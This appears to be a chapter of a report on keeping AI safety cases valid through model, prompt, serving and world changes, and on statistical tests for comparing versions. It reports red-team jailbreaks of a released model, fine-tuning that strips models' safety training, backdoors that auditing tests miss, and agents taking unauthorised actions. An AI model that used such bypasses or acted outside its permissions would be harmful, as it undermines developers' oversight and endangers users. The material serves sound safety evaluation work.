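Engineers often change serving software without intending to affect the model's answers. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, and two days later the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) also reports that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so the error affected some users' requests far more often than average.

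Two more bugs followed in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes dropped the most likely next word, because steps in the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different words highest. Anthropic had used a workaround for this problem since December 2024. It removed the workaround when it thought it had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had masked.

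Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases failed to reveal the extent of these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also concedes that it relied too much on noisy tests. User complaints prompted the investigation. Anthropic describes lower quality, not lower safety, but a similar fault could invalidate a safety claim.

Suppose a routing error sends some of the hypothetical assistant's tasks to a faulty server, where it takes unauthorised actions in 1% of tasks instead of 0.1%. If 0.8% of tasks go to that server, the overall rate is about 0.11%, and claim C still holds. If a traffic change raises the share to 16%, the overall rate rises to 0.24%, which is above the 0.2% limit, so claim C fails even though neither the model nor the faulty server has changed.

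*Compression* deliberately reduces a model's precision to save memory. Compressing Reflection AI's Beam model did not clearly change how often it refused harmful requests, but similar averages can hide different behaviour. Suppose a full model answers 111 of 1,000 harmful requests and its compressed version answers 115. The compressed model might answer the same 111 and four others. Or it might answer 54 that the full model refused, and refuse 50 that the full model answered. If most of those 54 concern weapons, a claim about weapons could fail even though the average barely changes.

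A developer can check for this by comparing the full and compressed models' answers to each request. It should also run the full model twice on the same requests, because some answers will differ by chance even without compression.

### The world: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Before the launch, government bodies, private firms and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models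 for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic describes no change to the model between the release and the order, so the technique presumably worked from the first day. The report changed what people knew about the safeguards and made attackers more likely to learn the technique.

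Accounts conflict on how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes AISI red team leader Xander Davies as saying that his team built a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After two more days, it sometimes worked for tasks with several steps. AISI called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

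Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak could be true despite all this. But it only describes what attackers have managed so far, so a new attack could make it false at any time, even without a new version of the system. Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

The company retrained a classifier to block the reported technique. The company says the technique now fails in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also wrongly flags more routine coding. The 99% figure is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks other techniques. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Fable 5.1 later allowed users to look for vulnerabilities, which is much the same activity that had caused the alarm in June.

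Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for rating a jailbreak: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The first and last can change while the model stays the same. A jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less danger if a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and more if someone publishes the technique. A developer therefore needs to track new attacks and competing models as well as its own changes.

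### A model that keeps learning

Each of these changes produces a version that the developer can test, at least in principle, but a model that updates its own weights while people use it has no fixed version to test.

Agents are already getting better at learning from practice. In July 2026, ByteDance introduced EdgeBench, which measures how quickly an agent improves at a task after deployment. Its tasks are ones on which older and newer models perform similarly at the first attempt. Newer agents learned much faster, and learning speed doubled every three months, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. An inability claim based on first attempts can therefore become false after deployment. For example, the hypothetical assistant might solve 8 of the 100 biology tasks behind claim A when it is new, which is within the limit of 10, but solve 15 after a month of related work.

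Learning also makes failure rates harder to measure. The indicator for claim C counts unauthorised actions in 10,000 consecutive tasks on one version, but if the assistant's weights change after every task, no version completes more than one. The developer could average over recent tasks instead, but the average would lag behind changes in the true rate. If the true rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% of its value each day, it reaches the limit of 0.2% after about 70 days. The average over the previous 30 days would then be about 0.17%, and it would take another two weeks to cross the limit, even without random error.

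One solution is to let a private copy of the model learn, and release a fixed snapshot of it at intervals after testing. Users would get improvements later, but each release would again have its own evidence. Another is to keep the weights fixed and store what the system learns in a memory that the developer can inspect and erase. This makes the learning easier to undo, but users' systems would still differ. OpenAI has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy, but it has seen cases in which a user's stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, and a test with an empty memory would miss those cases.

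## Tracing a change through a safety case

A developer who knows which part of a system has changed still has to work out which claims the change puts in doubt. This is difficult because the parts of a safety case depend on each other, so one change can require many more. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid set out a method for tracing these effects, and much later work builds on it. They developed the method at the University of York for conventional engineering, drawing on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce.

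### From a change to a repaired argument

The method needs a safety case that explicitly links each claim to its supporting claims and evidence, and to its *context*, meaning the definitions and assumptions under which the claim holds. Kelly and McDermid diagram these links in Goal Structuring Notation, then work through five steps.

First, someone has to recognise that something has challenged the safety case, which is hard when the system has not changed. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer that warns train drivers when they pass a danger signal. The safety case assumes that drivers respond to it. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption becomes false. The same could happen if users of an AI agent start approving every permission request without reading it.

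Second, the engineers locate the challenge in the argument, as a change to a particular requirement, piece of evidence or item of context. Third, they follow its effects along the links, using these rules:

- A change to evidence challenges every claim that relies on it.
- A change to a claim challenges the claims above that it helps to support, the claims and evidence below that support it, and its link to its context.
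- A change to context challenges every claim stated in that context, and all the claims and evidence beneath those claims.

The rules give the *potential impact* of the change, which is everything it could affect. An engineer then examines each flagged item to find the *actual impact*, which is what the change has undermined. Software can follow the links, but Kelly and McDermid leave the judgement about actual impact to a person.

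The fourth step is to choose a repair. Engineers can weaken the damaged claim, narrow the context in which it applies, find more evidence or change the system. If version 2 of the assistant took unauthorised actions in 0.3% of tasks, the developer could raise the limit in claim C to 0.4%, withdraw the tools involved, or train the model further. Raising the limit would work only if the claims above C would still hold. Further training would challenge claims A and B too, so the developer has to trace the repair through the safety case just like the original change. When several claims need repair, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) recommends prioritising them by the cost of the new evidence and how critical each claim is to safety.

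Finally, the engineers repair the safety case from the top down. They restate the highest damaged claim if necessary, then the claims beneath it, until current evidence supports each claim again.

### A flawed tool in a reactor's safety case

Kelly and McDermid illustrate the method with a computer that controls a nuclear reactor and has to respond within 5 seconds. Two main pieces of evidence support the claim that it does. An analysis of the program code gave a worst-case time of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. The engineers later discover a flaw in the analysis tool.

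The flaw casts doubt on the results of the analysis, and therefore on the claim that the worst case is 2.7 seconds. It could also affect the 5-second claim, which rests partly on that figure. But the tests did not use the flawed tool, and their result of 2.4 seconds is well below the limit, so the actual impact does not extend beyond the 2.7-second claim.

The engineers could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair, or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new analysis gave 2.9 seconds, they would restate the 2.7-second claim and leave the 5-second claim unchanged. They would also have to preserve the original analysis's assumption that the times it used for individual computer instructions were correct.

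Without the analysis, the argument depends heavily on the safety margin. Tests cover only the situations the testers tried, so the true worst case could be slower than 2.4 seconds, though it would have to take more than twice as long to break the limit. If the slowest test had taken 4.9 seconds, losing the analysis would have been far more serious.

Kelly and McDermid compare a margin to the "crumple zone" of a car, because it absorbs a change before the change reaches the claims above. Diverse evidence helps because a fault in one source need not affect the others. Both are worth building into a safety case before anything changes. But a margin does not help if nobody knows how large the effect of a change is. The engineers could rely on the margin because the reactor's computer had not changed and they had lost only part of the evidence about it.

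### False alarms and missing numbers

*Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews research from 2000 to 2020 on tracing changes through a safety case and covers 65 papers describing 26 approaches. Nearly all the approaches also flag items that a change has not undermined. Fifteen find only the items that a change affects directly and do not follow its effects through the rest of the argument. Nine give no guidance on updating the safety case.

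Only two of the 26 approaches measure the size of a change's impact. One was designed to calculate how a change affects confidence in the argument, but its developers did not explain how to implement it. The other works only for hardware failure rates. None of the 26 handles changes to contextual assumptions, so when an assumption changes, an engineer must manually check every argument that depends on it.

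False alarms are safer than missed effects, but they take up engineers' time, and engineers may learn to dismiss warnings, as the train drivers did. The same research group later built a partly automated method for machine learning. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a pedestrian detector in a self-driving car. The method covers arguments that the developer used enough data, and calculates how new kinds of input affect data sets and performance requirements. It is a useful advance, but it would not reveal whether further training makes a model more or less likely to follow instructions.

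### How much each part can change

Sensitivity analysis addresses the shortage of numbers. In *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat calculate how much more often each part of a system could fail before the whole system exceeded its failure limit. Their example is the computer that sends braking commands in a hypothetical aircraft. The probability of losing those commands must be below 33 in a million per flight and is estimated at 1.5 in a million.

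One possible cause is a monitor that wrongly reports a fault, which can disable the braking commands by itself. This has a probability of 0.8 in a million, which could rise 40-fold, to about 32 in a million, before the whole system reached the limit. An electronics failure in one of the two computer channels is much more likely, at 150 in a million, but it disables the commands only if something else fails too, so its probability could rise more than 900-fold. The engineers should therefore pay more attention to a change in the monitor, although it fails far less often.

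Jaradat and colleagues record each allowance in a *safety contract*. If a change keeps the part within its allowance, the contract holds and the safety case needs no further repair. The contract also assumes that no other part becomes less reliable, that failures remain independent, and that the system's structure stays the same. Jaradat's later thesis, *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (2018), compared these allowances with data from systems in operation, which makes a contract similar to a safety performance indicator.

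Assuming that only one part gets worse is risky for AI. For claim B, the assistant's model might answer 50 of the 1,000 harmful cyber requests, with the classifiers blocking 40 of the answers and letting 10 through. The limit is 20. The system would stay within it if the model answered up to 100 requests and the classifiers still missed 20% of the answers, or if the model still answered 50 and the classifiers missed up to 40%.

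Now suppose version 2 answers 80 requests and the classifiers miss 30% of the answers. Each figure is within its own allowance, but 24 harmful answers get through. One change to the weights could cause both increases, because a classifier that checks the model's replies may be less accurate on the new model's style.

### Flagging fewer items

Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, a group led from McMaster University, sort the contents of a safety case into items to revise, recheck or reuse (*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, 2017). Their basic method is designed never to miss an affected item, so it also flags unaffected ones. They propose six ways to reduce these false alarms without missing any affected items.

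Kokaly and colleagues use the example of a car's sliding door, which must not open or close above 15 km/h. The engineers remove a backup switch that enforced this limit. At first, if a claim mentions the switch, the method marks every component name in that claim for revision. Kokaly and colleagues then link each name to its own component, so that only the switch's name needs revising. If a revision costs 2 units and a recheck costs 1, the total falls from 48 units to 28. This shows how the saving arises, but the costs are invented and the example is small.

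Another technique lists the kinds of change that matter to each claim. If the software can now also report that the door is stuck, a claim about what happens when the door is open does not need revising. Engineers also do not need to recheck a claim when someone renames a component consistently or when the claim's evidence becomes stronger. If either of two claims is enough to support a conclusion, the conclusion stands while engineers recheck one of them. Kokaly and colleagues concede that confidence in the conclusion may still fall, as it would in the reactor example.

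These techniques are safe only if people correctly describe the links and the effects of each change. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) shows that software can identify which assurance a change has damaged if the developer writes the safety case in a formal language. Formal language suits a precise requirement, such as a door staying shut above 15 km/h, much better than a loosely defined claim, such as one about "meaningful help" for a novice.

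The McMaster method also cannot identify when a new component requires a new claim. For example, adding a web browser exposes the assistant to malicious instructions in web pages, a risk that claims A, B and C do not specifically address. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes building the safety case from a systematic analysis of how the system could cause harm. Updating that analysis after a change makes it easier to see which parts of the safety case to revise.

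### Version 2 of the assistant

Version 2 has new weights and a longer system prompt. The new weights challenge every test of the model's behaviour, and those tests support all three claims. The rules then extend the challenge up to the claim that the assistant is acceptably safe, and from there down to the rest of the evidence. Naive tracing therefore flags almost the entire safety case.

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers currently reassess the whole safety case when they retrain a machine-learning component. Even a small change to the training data can have unpredictable effects. Picardi and colleagues want to keep the unaffected parts of the safety case and reassess only the rest, but they had no strategy yet for doing this with a model that learns in stages.

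A developer can still avoid much of the work by recording what each piece of evidence depends on. The table lists these dependencies for eight pieces of evidence that might support the assistant's safety case.

| Evidence from version 1 | What it depends on | What version 2 needs |
|---|---|---|
| Biology tasks solved with the safeguards off | Weights and tools | A new test |
| Experts' view that those tasks are too hard for an unaided novice | What novices know | Nothing new |
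| Harmful cyber requests that got through the complete product | Weights, prompt and classifiers | A new test |
| Harmful requests that the input classifier caught by itself | Input classifier | Nothing new |
| Check that a classifier screens every reply | Serving software and classifiers | Nothing new |
| Unauthorised actions in 10,000 agent tasks | The whole version | A new test |
| Test that the permission software blocks forbidden actions | Permission software | Nothing new |
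| Human check of the grader's accuracy | Grader and the transcripts it reads | A check on some new transcripts |

Three tests need repeating, one needs a smaller check, and four pieces of evidence remain usable. The three tests are the most important evidence for the three claims, so the developer cannot release version 2 until it has repeated them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly argues that developers can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a workflow, but need new evidence for claims about a model's outputs if the model has changed materially.

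Version tags make this sorting possible. Jaradat and Graydon, in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, attach to each piece of evidence a list of the inputs that produced it and their version numbers. In their example of a vehicle's fuel gauge, if engineers change the software design from version 1.0 to 1.1, a search finds the analysis that used version 1.0 and flags it as out of date. The search can also follow indirect dependencies, such as a risk estimate that relies on an older component test. This helps with a limitation Kelly and McDermid acknowledge in their diagrams, which do not show how one piece of evidence depends on another.

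In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) add searchable subject tags and write evidence as formulas where they can. In their example of a driverless factory vehicle, a formula relates speed to braking distance, so when the speed changes, software can recalculate whether the safety condition still holds. No formula predicts the assistant's refusal rate from its weights, so software can find the outdated results for claims B and C, but replacing them requires a new test.

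It also helps to test safeguards separately. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this for account bans. One team attacks the assistant without being banned, but the developer adds a time penalty whenever a ban would have occurred. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines the penalty. New weights make the first team's results out of date, but not the second team's.

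The same reasoning applies to classifiers. An input classifier that reads only the user's request gives the same results on the same requests, whichever model comes after it. An output classifier reads the model's replies, so the developer has to retest it when the model's weights change.

Margins are less useful for version 2 than they were for the reactor. Claim C has a small margin, so it would still hold for version 1 if reviewers found two more failures in that version's transcripts. But nobody can assume that version 2's new weights will add only two failures.

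Diverse evidence has a similar weakness. If two different tests measure the assistant's honesty, a change to the weights makes both out of date. The evidence has to come from different parts of the version to survive such a change. For example, permission software limits an agent's actions regardless of the model's output. But it covers only the actions that someone thought to forbid, so it cannot replace the test for claim C.

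### Recording "no impact" decisions

Kelly and McDermid recommend that developers write down, for each piece of evidence they keep, why the change does not affect it. A good reason would be that the input classifier never sees the model's reply, so the change cannot affect the measurement. "We trained the model only on programming, so its biology results still hold" is a poor reason, because it is a prediction about the effects of training, and narrow training can change behaviour in unrelated areas.

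*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes rules for making these decisions. The developer classes each piece of evidence's dependence on each component as critical, relevant or peripheral, and each change as a patch, a minor change or a major change. If the dependence is critical, a major change invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a new test, and a patch requires review by a person. Each step down in dependence lowers the response by one level, until no action is needed. Evidence with no stated dependencies needs a new test after any change larger than a patch, because nobody can show that the change left it unaffected.

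In Srivastava's invented example of an agent that issues refunds, a major model update invalidates only one of four pieces of evidence. The scheme is clear and easy to automate, but nobody has tested whether it improves decisions. Its main weakness for AI is that it relies on the size of a change. xAI blamed a few lines of prompt for Grok's antisemitic posts. Under the scheme, those lines might have counted as a patch, which requires a review but no new test.

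### An unchanged filter in front of a stronger model

Version tags can also give false reassurance. The developer might replace the assistant's model with a far more capable one, keep the same filter, and find that the same share of harmful requests gets through. Claim B would still be true, but the product may be more dangerous because each harmful answer is more useful to an attacker.

Clymer and colleagues show how to calculate this. An attacker who makes r requests at a rate of Q per week needs r/Q weeks if there are no safeguards. Evading the safeguards takes a further E(r) weeks. The attacker gets the same answers either way, so the chance of success is the same but comes later:

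chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) weeks = chance without safeguards after r/Q weeks

The right-hand side depends on the model, so the risk can rise even if the filter delays attackers for just as long as before. Suppose an attacker is willing to spend 20 weeks and can make 20 useful requests a week. Each week of useful work requires another week of evading the filter, so the attacker gets 10 weeks of useful work and 200 answers. The table uses invented chances of success.

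| What the attacker has | Chance of success after 20 weeks | Increase due to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | – |
| Old model behind the filter | 1% | 0.5 percentage points |
| New model behind the same filter | 5% | 4.5 percentage points |

The added risk has grown ninefold. If the new model can give an attacker a 1% chance of success after only two weeks of useful work, the filter would have to make the attacker spend the other 18 weeks on evasion to bring the risk back to its old level. That is nine weeks of evasion for each week of useful work, instead of one.

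Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they designed it for harms that take an attacker weeks of work. It should not be the sole basis for a release decision. But it shows that the limit in claim B depends on an assumption about how much help the unprotected model can give. If the developer records that assumption as context in the safety case, Kelly and McDermid's rules will flag claim B when the model becomes more capable. The developer then has to repeat the test and also reconsider the 2% limit.

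Tracing will miss the problem if nobody wrote the assumption down, and the approaches that Cârlan and colleagues reviewed could not have handled the change automatically. A sensible precaution is to re-examine the limits in every safeguard claim whenever a test shows a substantial rise in capability.

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how a model's abilities can determine the safeguards it needs. In April, the company judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. It described Fable 5 as similarly capable but released it with strict safeguards, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports.

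### Which changes affect which claims

The table shows the usual starting point for each type of change. "Keep" means the evidence normally remains valid, provided the developer records why.

| Change | Inability (claim A) | Safeguard (claim B) | Behaviour (claim C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Repeat the capability tests | Repeat the test of the complete product, and reconsider the limit if the model is more capable | Repeat the agent tests |
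| System prompt | Keep, if testers already tried stronger prompts | Repeat the test of the complete product | Repeat the agent tests |
| Tools and memory | Repeat the tests with the new tool or a realistic memory | Check that the filters cover the new inputs and outputs | Repeat the tests on tasks that use the tool or memory |
| Safeguards | Keep, if the tests ran without safeguards | Repeat the test, including with new attacks | Keep, unless the safeguard also limits what the agent can do |
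| Compression and serving software | Repeat the tests if the model gets more time to think; otherwise review | Check coverage, and compare answers request by request | Test a sample of tasks on each type of server |
| The world | Review whether other tools now supply what the model lacks | Test newly published attacks | Review whether users now bring different tasks |

A change to the weights is the only one that always requires new tests of all three claims. A change to the safeguards usually doesn't affect an inability claim, which is a practical advantage of testing capabilities with the safeguards off.

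A change to the test itself needs separate treatment. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes between changes to the system, changes in how people use it, and changes in how testers judge its answers, because each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. If the developer replaces only the grader behind claim C, it can regrade the old transcripts instead of running the agent tests again.

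Small changes can also add up. Srivastava's scheme does not model this and leaves each organisation to set a limit on the total. If the assistant's developer edits the system prompt ten times and judges each edit harmless, the final prompt may be very different from the one it tested. The developer should trace the whole difference between the current version and the last one it tested, not only the latest edit.

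## Testing whether a new version is as safe as earlier ones

Tracing a change identifies the tests to repeat, but the developer still has to decide what result is good enough. Suppose the developer sends 200 harmful cyber requests to each version of the assistant. Two get through version 1 and six get through version 2, so the measured failure rate triples from 1% to 3%. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.28. This means that if the versions were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 28% of the time. The developer could therefore truthfully report no significant difference, even though the measured rate tripled.

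### No significant difference, equivalence and non-inferiority

A finding of *no significant difference* means only that the data are compatible with the two versions being the same. *Equivalence* means the data rule out a change larger than the tolerance in either direction. *Non-inferiority* means the data rule out a worsening larger than the tolerance but allow any amount of improvement.

A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the new version is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise (*Beyond Point Estimates*, 2026). The developer calculates a 95% upper bound on how much worse the new version could be, and the version passes if that bound is below the tolerance.

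The table applies all three ideas to invented results, with a tolerance of half a percentage point. It gives 90% confidence intervals because the upper limit of a 90% interval is the one-sided 95% upper bound.

| Failures, version 1 | Failures, version 2 | Change in percentage points | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 200 | 6 in 200 | −0.3 to +4.3 | No | No | No |
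| 50 in 5,000 | 50 in 5,000 | −0.3 to +0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50 in 5,000 | 25 in 5,000 | −0.8 to −0.2 | Yes, better | Yes | No |
| 1,000 in 100,000 | 1,200 in 100,000 | +0.1 to +0.3 | Yes, worse | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, version 2 is certainly worse, but by less than the developer has agreed to accept. Equivalence is the better standard when a change in either direction would be a problem. For example, a compressed model that refuses far more often than the original is no less safe, but something has gone wrong with the compression.

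A non-inferiority test needs a lot of data. With a baseline of 1%, a tolerance of half a point, a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of prompts per version is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 4,900

This assumes that version 2 is exactly as safe as version 1. If version 2's true rate were 1.2%, it would be only 0.3 percentage points from the tolerance, and the developer would need about 15,000 prompts. These sample sizes are for comparing the versions on cyber requests of that kind in general, whereas Claim B covers a fixed set of 1,000 requests.

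The choice of release rule can greatly affect whether a harmful update gets through. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update that was slightly beyond the tolerance in one of 32 task categories and better than the old model in the rest, with 512 test examples per category. A rule that released any update without statistically significant harm let this one through in 99.7% of trials. Checking whether each measured score was within the tolerance let it through in 41%, and a non-inferiority test in 2.6%. Testing on fewer examples gives noisier data, which makes the no-significant-harm rule easier to pass, so a developer who follows it has a reason to test less.

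The tolerance has to be set before anyone sees the results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and recommends a smaller one where mistakes have serious consequences. For a safety claim, the safety margin is a natural upper limit on the tolerance. For claim B, a tolerance of half a point lets a single update use up half the margin.

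### The CSIRO pattern for updates

Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offer a ready-made argument that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". It has four claims: the developer followed a formal change procedure, the new version shows "no statistically significant degradation" on safety benchmarks, the safety performance indicators are within limits declared in advance, and an audit trail shows that someone approved the revised safety case.

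The benchmark comparison is the weak part because the version with 6 failures in 200 would pass it. The indicators might reveal the problem later, but only after users had the new version. The fix is to require evidence that the new version is worse by no more than a stated tolerance.

Lee and colleagues do ask for non-inferiority in a different pattern, for systems whose answers nobody can mark as right or wrong. They illustrate it with a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, two human reviewers were inconsistent with each other 3.0% of the time, while a human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. The tolerance was 5%.

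If this tolerance refers to the difference between the two rates, it is larger than the baseline rate, so inconsistency could rise from 3% to almost 8% and the new process would still count as no worse. The data could have supported a stricter standard. If each bid gave one independent result per pair of reviewers, the upper bound on the increase in inconsistency would be about 2.6 percentage points.

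The case study is also unclear about what it compares with the 5%. It first defines Δ as the difference between the two rates, which is −0.2 points, but later reports Δ as 2.8%, which is the AI process's own rate. If Δ is the AI process's own rate, the 5% is an absolute limit and the test no longer compares the two processes. Six inconsistent results in 200 would then fail the test at 95% confidence, because the true rate could be as high as about 5.8%. A safety case should therefore state in words which quantity the tolerance applies to, such as "the increase in the failure rate, in percentage points".

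### Equal averages, different failures

Changes other than compression can also alter which requests get through without changing the average failure rate. Suppose the 1,000 requests behind claim B fall into ten categories of 100, one of which is ransomware. Version 1 fails once in each category, while version 2 fails only on ten ransomware requests. Both versions let through 1% of requests overall, but the failure rate on ransomware has risen from 1% to 10%.

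Changes of this kind are common in ordinary accuracy tests. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines *negative flips*, which are questions the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. On one programming benchmark, the old models solved between 121 and 296 problems, and after each update the new model failed 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict which answers would flip, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's internal activity. None worked best across all tasks and updates. The study measured whether small open models answered correctly, not whether they failed safety tests, but a developer has little reason to expect new safety failures to be easier to predict.

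One remedy is to set a tolerance for each category and release the new version only if it passes the test in every category. Zhang and colleagues show that the developer can run each test at the usual 5% level, however many categories there are. For example, a version that is less safe on ransomware than the tolerance allows can be released only if it passes the ransomware test, which it will do at most 5% of the time.

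A safe version is more likely to fail when it has to pass several tests. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten independent tests, a version exactly as safe as its predecessor needs about a 98% chance of passing each one. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, that takes about 10,600 prompts per category, or 106,000 in all. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a small public data set of digits, it kept the old model in every run because there was too little data to approve a new one. A developer will usually have to accept wider tolerances for most categories and concentrate its prompts on the few where failures would do the most harm.

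Running both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. *McNemar's test*, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses for paired results, counts only the prompts on which one version fails and the other does not. If the two versions disagree on 1% of prompts, the comparison for claim B needs about 2,500 prompts instead of 4,900. There is no reduction if the versions fail on entirely different prompts.

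Pairing can also reduce the work of human reviewers. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) points out that if both versions give the same final answer, the difference between them is zero and nobody has to label the answer. This helps most with short answers. Two refusals may be equally safe but worded differently, so someone or something still has to judge them.

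If a model does the judging, the same model has to grade both versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of AI graders on student essays and found that all five updates it examined significantly changed how severely the models graded. The changes had no consistent direction, even within one company's models. During the study, a provider restricted access to one of the graders, which is another reason to keep old transcripts for regrading.

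### Sequential tests for a change in behaviour

All these tests fix the number of prompts in advance. That is wasteful if a new version is obviously different after the first hundred. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It treats evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets that the two versions behave differently:

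1. Send the same prompt to the old and the new version.
2. Give each reply a *behaviour score* between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is.
3. Have a small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, convert each behaviour score into a number φ between −½ and ½. The network tries to give the old version's scores higher numbers than the new version's.
4. Calculate the *betting score*, (1 + φ(old) − φ(new)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
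5. Multiply the gambler's *wealth*, which starts at 1, by the betting score.
6. If the wealth has reached 1/α, report a change and stop. Otherwise train the network on the new scores and take another prompt.

α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, so at 5% the gambler's wealth has to grow from 1 to 20. If the versions behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every prompt without pushing the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

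The tolerance reduces the wealth slightly with each bet. Suppose that with zero tolerance, each prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.01. The wealth then reaches 20 after about 300 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.0038, it takes about 490 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.01, the reduction slightly exceeds the gain from each bet, so the wealth shrinks.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models to remove their safety training, saving ten altered versions of each. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

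Richter and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on five sets of tasks that had nothing to do with making it toxic, and all five versions became more toxic. The most toxic was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. They set a strict tolerance of 0.0038, based on how far Llama 3's scores moved when they changed only its sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test detected the increase in all five versions.

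These results are impressive for detecting changes, but the test cannot show non-inferiority. Its null hypothesis is that behaviour has stayed within the tolerance, so a failure to detect a change may only mean that the tester has not yet sent enough prompts. The test also flags improvements, and in a translation experiment it detected a switch to a better model in nearly every run after 100 samples. The tolerance measures how well a neural network can tell two sets of scores apart, which is hard to convert into a limit like "at most half a percentage point more failures".

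The test is also poor at finding isolated changes. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Claim C has a similar problem, because a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% changes the score on only one task in a thousand. The developer could run this test during training to catch large shifts early, and use the non-inferiority test only on the version it wants to release.

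### Detecting changes that nobody announced

A company that uses a model through an API (an interface for software) may not know when the developer releases a new version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to check, which is to send the letter "x" and request one *token* (a word or piece of a word). Some APIs also report the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method compares their averages over two periods.

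In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with openly published weights. They could not confirm the changes because the providers they contacted either did not reply or would not give details.

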